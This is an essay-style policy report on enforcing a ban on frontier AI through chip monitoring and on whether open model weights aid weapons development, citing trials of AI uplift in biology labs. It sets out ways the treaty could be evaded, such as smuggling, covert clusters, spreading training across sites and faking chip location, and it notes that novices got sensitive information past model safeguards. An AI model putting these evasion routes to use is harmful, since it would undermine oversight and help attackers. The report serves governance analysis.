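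The bigger difference is that CFC makers could sell a substitute. A ban on more powerful AI would let companies keep selling their existing models, but investors have paid for much more than those. And unlike the benefits of geoengineering, most of the profits from AI would go to the companies that decide whether to build it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that AI will probably become extremely useful well before its development has to stop. Maas likewise finds that people have more easily abandoned technologies that were far from completion and had no profitable uses along the way. In 2022, he also thought AI lacked the public aversion that had helped in other cases, but recent polls suggest that this has changed.

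Scher agrees with Grace that owners gain nothing from a machine that kills them, and thinks this difference favours a ban. People had no such selfish reason to hold back in the cases AI Impacts studied.

A conditional ban would also be unusual because it would have a planned end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined major arms and environmental treaties, including those on biological weapons and ozone, and found none that set out conditions for ending the whole agreement. The Asilomar rules are a better precedent, since officials relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. Biologists could gather that evidence from weakened bacteria in secure laboratories, but experiments on weaker AI may not be as informative.

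Most of the successful limits also worked despite some cheating. One gene-editing scientist harmed a few families at most, and the ozone layer could withstand several years of illegal CFCs. Even nine nuclear powers is a good result compared with what people expected in 1963. But Korzekwa warns that if a single superintelligence could endanger everyone, norms and regulations that worked as well as those for nuclear power would still not be good enough.

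## How would a ban be enforced, and where would it leak?

The fullest design so far for enforcing a ban is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Under it, enforcers would mainly watch computer chips. They could not monitor the air, as they can for CFCs, because training an AI model leaves no trace there. Many of the agreement's fifteen articles are modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as best guesses that need more study.

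### Why chips?

A ban would be easier to enforce on chips than on code and data, which people can copy in minutes and hide anywhere. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them, mostly at two or three plants. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China is developing its own supply chain, but inspectors could still monitor most of the world's production by watching a few firms.

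Large groups of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An Nvidia H100, the chip the draft uses as its unit, draws 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them needs 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect its power lines, substations and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect that sites with fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find.

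### Members and limits

The United States and China would lead the agreement and be the first members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt with China might gain a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. They therefore want nearly every country to join. Members could keep buying and using AI chips under supervision, but non-members could not buy any. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

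| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Over 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, on site |
| Training a new model | Under 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Over 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

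Developers already train models with more computation than the top limit would allow. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models. The technical body could also allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few hobbyists. At a realistic speed, sixteen H100s would take a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor large sites continuously, because monthly visits would miss almost every such run.

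### Finding and watching the chips

Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Registering the smallest covered clusters, with 16 to 100 chips, would take two years. The treaty text requires countries to register all covered clusters within 120 days, so Scher and colleagues don't expect countries to meet that deadline. But most chips are in a few large sites, so inspectors would be monitoring the majority within days.

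Officials would look for the remaining chips by searching sales records, interviewing the technicians who build data centres, paying people to hand chips in, and posing as black-market buyers. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination. Officials would count a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction.

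Inspectors would have to tell forbidden training from permitted use. They could install cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same result. If they still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

### Limits on research

Better methods can let a small training run produce a model that used to require a large one. The draft would therefore ban or control research on general training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

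Limits on research are the most intrusive part of the design by Scher and colleagues, and the hardest to verify. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough that governments could interview them and notice when one changes jobs. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a completely new approach to AI, and that foreign intelligence agencies might miss them.

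### Inspections, sanctions and force

A member that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection. The suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, and each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The weakness is that the Council would have to approve an inspection by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled this provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes to stop it. Under the draft, the two countries would also run independent checks with their own intelligence agencies. These might alert one of them to a secret project, but would not give its inspectors access to the site.

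Members would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against violators and countries outside the agreement. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres, and the other members would promise in advance not to treat this as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters, and members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

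Scher and colleagues cite the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The threat of such attacks is much less believable against the United States or China, which are also the countries most able to build superintelligence. The draft's commentary describes some alternatives, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but the agreement doesn't include them.

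The draft also has a slower, staged route. The two powers would start with joint declarations, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Then they would open secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in this stage. Negotiators would settle the training limits in the third stage, and governments would enforce them in the fourth. The staged route gives rivals time to build trust, but every year of preparation adds chips for inspectors to find, and Scher and colleagues also want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system.

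### What can inspectors verify today?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses the available ways of checking compliance, assuming that a rich, capable state is trying to cheat.

| Method | What it still needs | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Permission to enter | Leave some chips undeclared |
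| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Willing witnesses | Tell few people about the project |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Develop training methods that need less communication |
| Chips that report their own location | Better security inside the chip | Extract the chip's secret key and fake its position |
| A tamper-proof processor attached to each chip | Up to two years of design and testing, then installation | Break the seal without detection |
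| Repeating declared work to check it | A data centre that both sides trust | Do the forbidden work on other chips |

Most of the methods they studied need years of research. They also think inspectors would struggle to identify training from power use alone if the operator tried to disguise it. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on location-reporting hardware.

Scher and Thiergart are still hopeful, because physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors who can see the machines in person don't need technology that reports where the machines are. But verification then depends on two rivals letting each other's officials into some of their most valuable buildings.

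### How quickly would a fixed limit erode?

If training methods improve threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in five years' time will achieve as much as

10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶

operations do today. The largest current runs probably use more than 10²⁶, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer could therefore obey the limit and still produce a model close to today's frontier.

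The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. The study covered only pre-training, and most newer estimates that also count post-training are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured 16 to 60 times a year among models from 2023 to 2025 and projects about twentyfold next.

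| Yearly gain | What a run of 10²⁴ operations equals after five years, in today's terms | Time until it equals 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 years |
| 3× | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10²⁹ | 2 years |
| 20× | 3.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 years |

Tenfold is probably the better figure for planning, because a developer trying to get the most from a limited run would use every available method. On that figure, the limit would hold back today's frontier abilities for about two years instead of four. The five-year results for the faster rates deserve much less trust, because they describe models far beyond any that exist, while the high estimates measure how efficiently developers can match abilities that already exist. Part of that efficiency comes from distillation, which needs a stronger model to copy.

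Algorithmic progress might also slow under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains to a few inventions that help large training runs much more than small ones. It estimates that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold improvement at 10¹⁶ operations. The slowdown would be smaller near the draft's upper limit, which is a hundred million times higher.

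Even under a ban on research, developers could make some gains by adopting methods that others already know. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. If a less efficient developer obtained the best one's methods, through a leak or by hiring its staff, it could make several years' worth of progress at once.

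Scher and colleagues would respond by slowing research and lowering the limits as methods improved. The technical body's director could lower the limits immediately, and the change would hold for 30 days before either power could veto it. But the limits can't fall for long, because a chip limit that dropped threefold a year would go from sixteen H100s to about five, then two, then less than one in the third year. At tenfold a year, it would fall below one chip in the second year.

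*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible. A ban meant to last decades therefore depends on the limits on research, even though they are hard to verify.

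### Smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China, despite American export controls. Even 1,000 of these chips, gathered in one place, could complete a banned training run in twelve days.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia has developed a tool to detect smuggling, but Huang acknowledged that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

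Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting them, and got no clear answer. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes how the company grew. In late 2023, the United States blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China. Three weeks later, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because the buyer was officially not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it.

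In November 2026, the American government began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also barred China from renting large numbers of the chips it is not allowed to buy.

The Megaspeed affair exposes a weakness in the draft, because inspectors would rely heavily on sales records. A record names the buyer but may not show who controls the buyer or where the chips are now. Scher and colleagues don't expect records to be enough, so they add physical searches, informers and undercover purchases. Inspectors would also have an advantage over American export officials, because China would have promised under the agreement to find the chips itself, whereas it has little reason to help enforce export rules meant to hold it back. If China wanted to cheat, though, smuggled chips would be ideal, since no accurate record shows where they went.

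### Secret state projects

Scher and colleagues list covert projects by member states among the main ways their agreement could fail. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, but a secret AI project might need only a few hundred.

For now, a government evading the ban would need a lot of chips. Matching a run of 10²⁶ operations within three months would take about 12,800 H100s, costing roughly $400 million. They would use 9 megawatts before cooling, enough to give intelligence agencies a good chance of finding them. But if methods improved tenfold a year, 128 chips could do the same work after two years, and a government could put those in the basement of an office building.

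Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards, because they doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centres. Tracking works for new chips but can't account for those already missing. The draft also permits lighter physical inspection of sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres. Governments might refuse to sign without this exception, but it would give a state that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so.

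Scher and colleagues reply that whistleblowers, as well as satellites, could expose a secret project. Such a project needs researchers, builders and technicians, and some of them may fear superintelligence themselves. The draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues concede that they can't predict how well this would work, and that letting countries keep their AI chips would allow a country that cheated to move quickly. If every country destroyed its chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They accepted a shorter warning so that people could keep using existing AI.

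### Training spread over many sites

Someone evading the ban could also split 128 chips among eight buildings, sixteen in each. Each cluster would be too small to require registration, and together they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about three months if splitting up the chips didn't slow them down.

In practice, splitting training across sites would slow it somewhat, because chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights during training, and ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Developers can reduce the problem by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges, and some have already trained models over the internet this way. Scher and Thiergart consider progress in this technique one of the core difficulties of verification, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres because of it.

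Under the draft, chips that work together count as one cluster wherever they are, so the eight buildings would be breaking the rules. But governments would have to notice the connection, and the data passing between the sites could look like any other encrypted traffic. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chip sales for signs of stockpiling and banning research that makes scattered training more efficient. At declared sites, inspectors could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, leaving each group enough to send out written answers but too little to train with other groups. None of this would stop a careful operator with undeclared chips from using methods that researchers have already published.

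### Gains made after training

Developers can improve a finished model cheaply. The fine-tuning that gave DeepSeek-V3 much of R1's reasoning ability reportedly cost about $10,000. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $10,000 buys at most 2 × 10²² operations. Under the draft, inspectors would have had to approve the work, but it would have used at most a fifth of the 10²³ operations allowed for further training of older models.

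People can also get more from a model without changing its weights, by giving it more time to reason, better instructions or better tools. The training limits don't cover these gains, but the technical body would test models to measure them and could tighten other limits in response. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan may depend too heavily on developers needing large training runs to make progress, and that models which improve by reasoning for longer are an early sign that this is changing.

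The most serious version of this problem is AI that speeds up AI research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do this to any great extent. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

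If METR is right, limiting training would no longer be enough, and governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more invasive and that nobody knows how hard it would be. AI companies already screen customers' requests for signs of weapons work, and could in principle screen them for forbidden research. But the owner of sixteen H100s could use a published model for AI research without an inspector knowing. The chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold all of DeepSeek-R1. R1 is well behind the best models of 2026, but the same chips could run any published model of that size.

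## Is publishing a powerful model like publishing weapons know-how?

People can privately ask a published model about germs and poisons, so some critics compare publishing a powerful model to publishing instructions for a weapon. The comparison is strongest if instructions are what would-be attackers lack and a model supplies them better than a library or a search engine does. Several past disputes over weapons research give evidence about what attackers lacked, and since 2023 researchers have tested experimentally what models add.

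### From the 1918 flu to open weights

In October 2005, American scientists announced that they had rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. Its full genome went into a public database. Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy, who had disagreed in 2000 about giving up whole fields of technology, protested together in a *New York Times* article, "Recipe for Destruction". They argued that no responsible scientist would publish exact plans for an atomic bomb, and that the genome was more dangerous because making the virus would take no rare material such as plutonium, and a contagious virus could kill far more people than one bomb.

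A federal biosecurity board had reviewed the research and supported publication, because other scientists could use it to develop vaccines and drugs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has made a weapon from the genome in the 21 years since. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out the danger, because few people have tried to exploit it.

Early arguments about publishing AI concerned source code. In 2012, Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who worked on an open-source project to build human-level AI, favoured openness partly because outsiders could inspect the design. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against openness in December 2015, when OpenAI launched with a promise to share its research, because he feared that publication would help careless developers finish first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, accepted much of this in an email to his co-founders a few weeks later. He wrote that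 if safe AI turned out to be harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known comparison. He said that publishing the weights of the largest models is like letting people buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack, an American electronics chain. His reasoning is more about materials than knowledge. Most groups can't build an atomic bomb because they can't get enriched uranium or plutonium. Similarly, the cost of training keeps most groups from building a frontier model, and publishing the weights lets them have one without paying that cost.

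The opinion piece *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* calls for licensed access to powerful models, and points out that governments already restrict nuclear technology, chemical weapons and the ingredients for them. But those controls mostly cover materials, equipment and the weapons themselves, and do much less to stop people from reading about the subject. How good a precedent they are for restricting weights therefore depends on whether weights are more like uranium or a textbook.

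*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a version of the argument that is mainly about know-how, and credits it to the writer Holden Karnofsky. The people who know how to make a biological weapon are almost never the people who want to use one. AI could teach the necessary skills to people who already have the motive.

### Information hazards and the vulnerable world

In a 2011 paper, Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished specific data, such as a pathogen's genome or a bomb blueprint, from general ideas, such as splitting atoms to power a bomb. Even repeating a known fact can be hazardous if it shows attackers which of many known facts matter.

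A model's weights are data, but nobody can read a weapon design directly from them. The danger is in what the model will produce when asked, which depends partly on the user's skill in asking. Reviewers can remove a dangerous paragraph from a paper before publication, but a developer can't list everything its model might explain.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb at home from ordinary materials. Governments could not have controlled the materials, and once the method was known, a few people would have used it to destroy cities. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he attributes this more to luck than to care.

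Real bombs required scarce materials as well as a design. Publication is therefore most dangerous when an attacker needs little else. Kurzweil and Joy thought this was nearly true of viruses, but the thought experiment can't show whether they were right.

### When was know-how the barrier?

In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from unclassified sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it, and experts at the laboratory told them what the result would have been. By 1967, they had a design that the laboratory considered workable and comparable in force to the Hiroshima bomb. The exercise, known as the Nth Country Experiment, suggested that basic bomb design was no longer much of a secret. But the physicists never had to obtain plutonium or build anything, and governments have found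 those steps much harder.

In 1979, the American government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland, who had little scientific training, had worked it out from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information and the government dropped its case. The magazine then published the article, and nobody has shown that it helped any country to get a hydrogen bomb. A country needs a working atomic bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, so Morland's readers still faced all the difficulties that the Livermore physicists had avoided.

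Secrecy might matter more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because attackers don't need plutonium to make them. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. The US federal biosecurity board asked the journals to leave out the methods. Supporters of full publication replied that people monitoring wild viruses needed to know which mutations to look for. Officials considered giving the details only to scientists who needed them, but found no practical way to do so. The board reversed its position after the scientists revised their papers. Both papers appeared in full in 2012, and no known attack has drawn on them.

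AI developers have had similar trouble with restricted sharing. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online.

Even complete instructions may not be enough to build a weapon, because the work also takes tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on it so heavily that the world might partly lose the ability to make them if designers stopped working. In 1947 Britain decided to build a bomb, and it took more than five years even though British scientists had helped build the American one.

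Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reached a similar conclusion about germ weapons in the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. When Soviet managers moved anthrax production to a new plant, they needed several years to get it working, even with written procedures and experienced staff. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and a member with graduate training in virology. Its attempted attacks with anthrax and botulinum toxin had no known victims, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve gas, was deadly.

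In the nuclear cases, then, published know-how added little because materials and industry were the barrier. In the biological programmes, know-how was a barrier, but much of it was the kind people don't learn from a paper. A model would be more dangerous than a paper if it could help people learn that kind too.

### How a model differs from a blueprint

| Feature | Published weapon design | Published model |
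|---|---|---|
| Can the publisher take it back? | No | No |
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Control over who gets it | None | None |
| What the recipient gets | A fixed text to understand alone | A working tool that also answers questions |
| Harmless uses | Few | Most of its uses |
| Value for defence | Low for a bomb, higher for a virus | Potentially high, but uneven |
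| What else an attacker needs | Materials, equipment and skill | Chips to run it and, for a physical weapon, materials and equipment |

The comparison is sound on the first three points. But unlike a blueprint, a model can explain a step again in simpler words if the reader misunderstands it, or suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update issued that October, accepts that instructions for biological weapons may already be online, but notes that AI can give more detailed and tailored help. It adds that this help may spread some of the specialised skills whose absence used to hold people back.

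A model can also do part of the work itself. In *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, McPhillips (2026) reports that scientists used an AI program to write the genomes of viruses unlike any known in nature. These viruses infect bacteria, and doctors might one day use similar ones to treat antibiotic-resistant infections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most specialised AI tools for biology are open-weight, and that some skills useful for weapons are also useful for medicine.

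Because of that overlap, restricting a language model does more harm than restricting a bomb blueprint. Few people have an innocent use for a blueprint, so keeping it secret deprives society of little. Nearly everyone who downloads a language model wants help with something like programming or research, and would lose that help if the developer withheld the weights. These uses don't make the model any safer, but they make the case for withholding it weaker than the case for withholding an equally dangerous blueprint.

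The need for chips provides less protection than the need for plutonium, because people can rent chips by the hour and smaller models run on a laptop. But someone who has a model's weights and wants to make a germ still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in it, so owning the weights isn't like owning a nuclear weapon, contrary to Hinton's comparison. The comparison would be closer for a model that could do great damage by itself, by hacking or escaping control.

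### When does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, developed a general way to answer this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They start with what attackers could do without the publication. Publication makes little difference to a group that would have discovered the same thing, or to one that can't understand or apply it. It most helps groups in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it.

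How much publication helps defenders depends mainly on whether an effective defence exists and how easily it can spread. Publishing a software flaw often improves security, because programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send the repair to everyone over the internet. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners could protect themselves fully only by replacing their master-key systems, so publication did less for defence. Publishing nuclear know-how helps defenders even less, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

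Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to the master keys than to the software flaw, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so a publication could harm security on balance and still be worthwhile.

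They also reject the common excuse that somebody else will publish the same thing soon. If every researcher reasoned that way, everything would be published, so they advise researchers to ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. This is good advice for a profession with shared norms, but it is harder to apply when the next publisher may be a company in a rival country that doesn't accept the rule.

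Different parts of a release help different people. A new scientific insight mostly helps strong laboratories that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled programmers, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model. But in 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about models that could produce fake news, not ones that could teach virology. A model that teaches well would extend the Goldilocks zone downwards to people who could never have used a scientific paper, but it would change much less for a state with its own weapons scientists.

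Defenders may be at the greatest disadvantage in biology. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic warned that capable models might let people quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones, but it opposes a blanket ban on open weights and wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Its warning assumes that a model can help an attacker complete the laboratory work, and researchers have begun to test that assumption.

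### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. A random half could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off.

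The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was harmless. The organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The assessors didn't know which samples came from which group.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

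Some of the other results favoured AI. In the group with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They ran this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

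The participants did not find the models especially helpful. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a pipette. The group with AI lost some confidence in it over the weeks, while the group without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial probably does rule out a very large effect of that summer's models on beginners' performance.

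The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because a determined attacker could work for more than eight weeks and more than four hours a day. About 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture, so more practised users might have got more help from them.

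### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

A later study complicates many readers' conclusion that the trial proved tacit knowledge still protects people. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses participants' notebooks and conversations to examine the DNA assembly task, the only one that the AI group completed less often than the internet group. Before touching any equipment, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method, which they could do entirely on a computer.

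The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 attempted an assembly that could have worked, and 12 of these succeeded. The success rate in the laboratory was therefore about 41%, not the 21% that the earlier count implied. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

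Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models in the trial often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better. Repeating the trial with them could therefore show a larger effect, but nobody has yet published a trial of comparable size that uses them.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn to use a pipette within weeks, even without supervision, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. The trial partly supports this view, since more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells. But over 90%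 of the participants failed to complete the core tasks in a well-equipped laboratory, so the whole sequence is harder than its easiest part.

### What models add on a computer

Researchers have found much larger effects when the work is answering questions and writing plans. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

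The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar result. Non-experts who used AI to write a procedure for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people using only the internet. That increase would raise a 20% chance of success to 54%. The report also says that novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more did better. It gives no numbers for this, and Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success. Those who consulted the model more may have done better because they were keener.

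The effects on planning seem to have grown as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares trials and reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit, while a trial of Claude Opus 4 a year later found that people with the model scored 2.5 times as well as those without it. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tests have become too easy to be informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real attacks.

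In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already concluded that models could guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. Their evidence was examples of what models could explain. The Cambridge trial is better evidence about beginners, because following an explanation turned out to be much harder than getting one.

Few of these studies concern published models specifically. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the company's first open-weight model, reports that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Those figures describe the model as released. People can remove its refusals afterwards, so the figures don't show how much it could help an attacker.

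### The people nobody has tested

Experts in neighbouring subjects may be a greater concern than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they could use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A chemist or a plant biologist already has some laboratory skill and can spot a bad answer, so they know enough to use AI's help but still have something to gain from it. There are far fewer such people than beginners, but each would need much less help. One of the Cambridge trial's organisers explains in a note published by METR (2026) that trials with expert teams would be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

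Better results for beginners in a future trial would still be a warning. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a trial finding AI made novices five times as likely to succeed would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. That is only their opinion, and they had overestimated the results of the original trial, expecting 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks.

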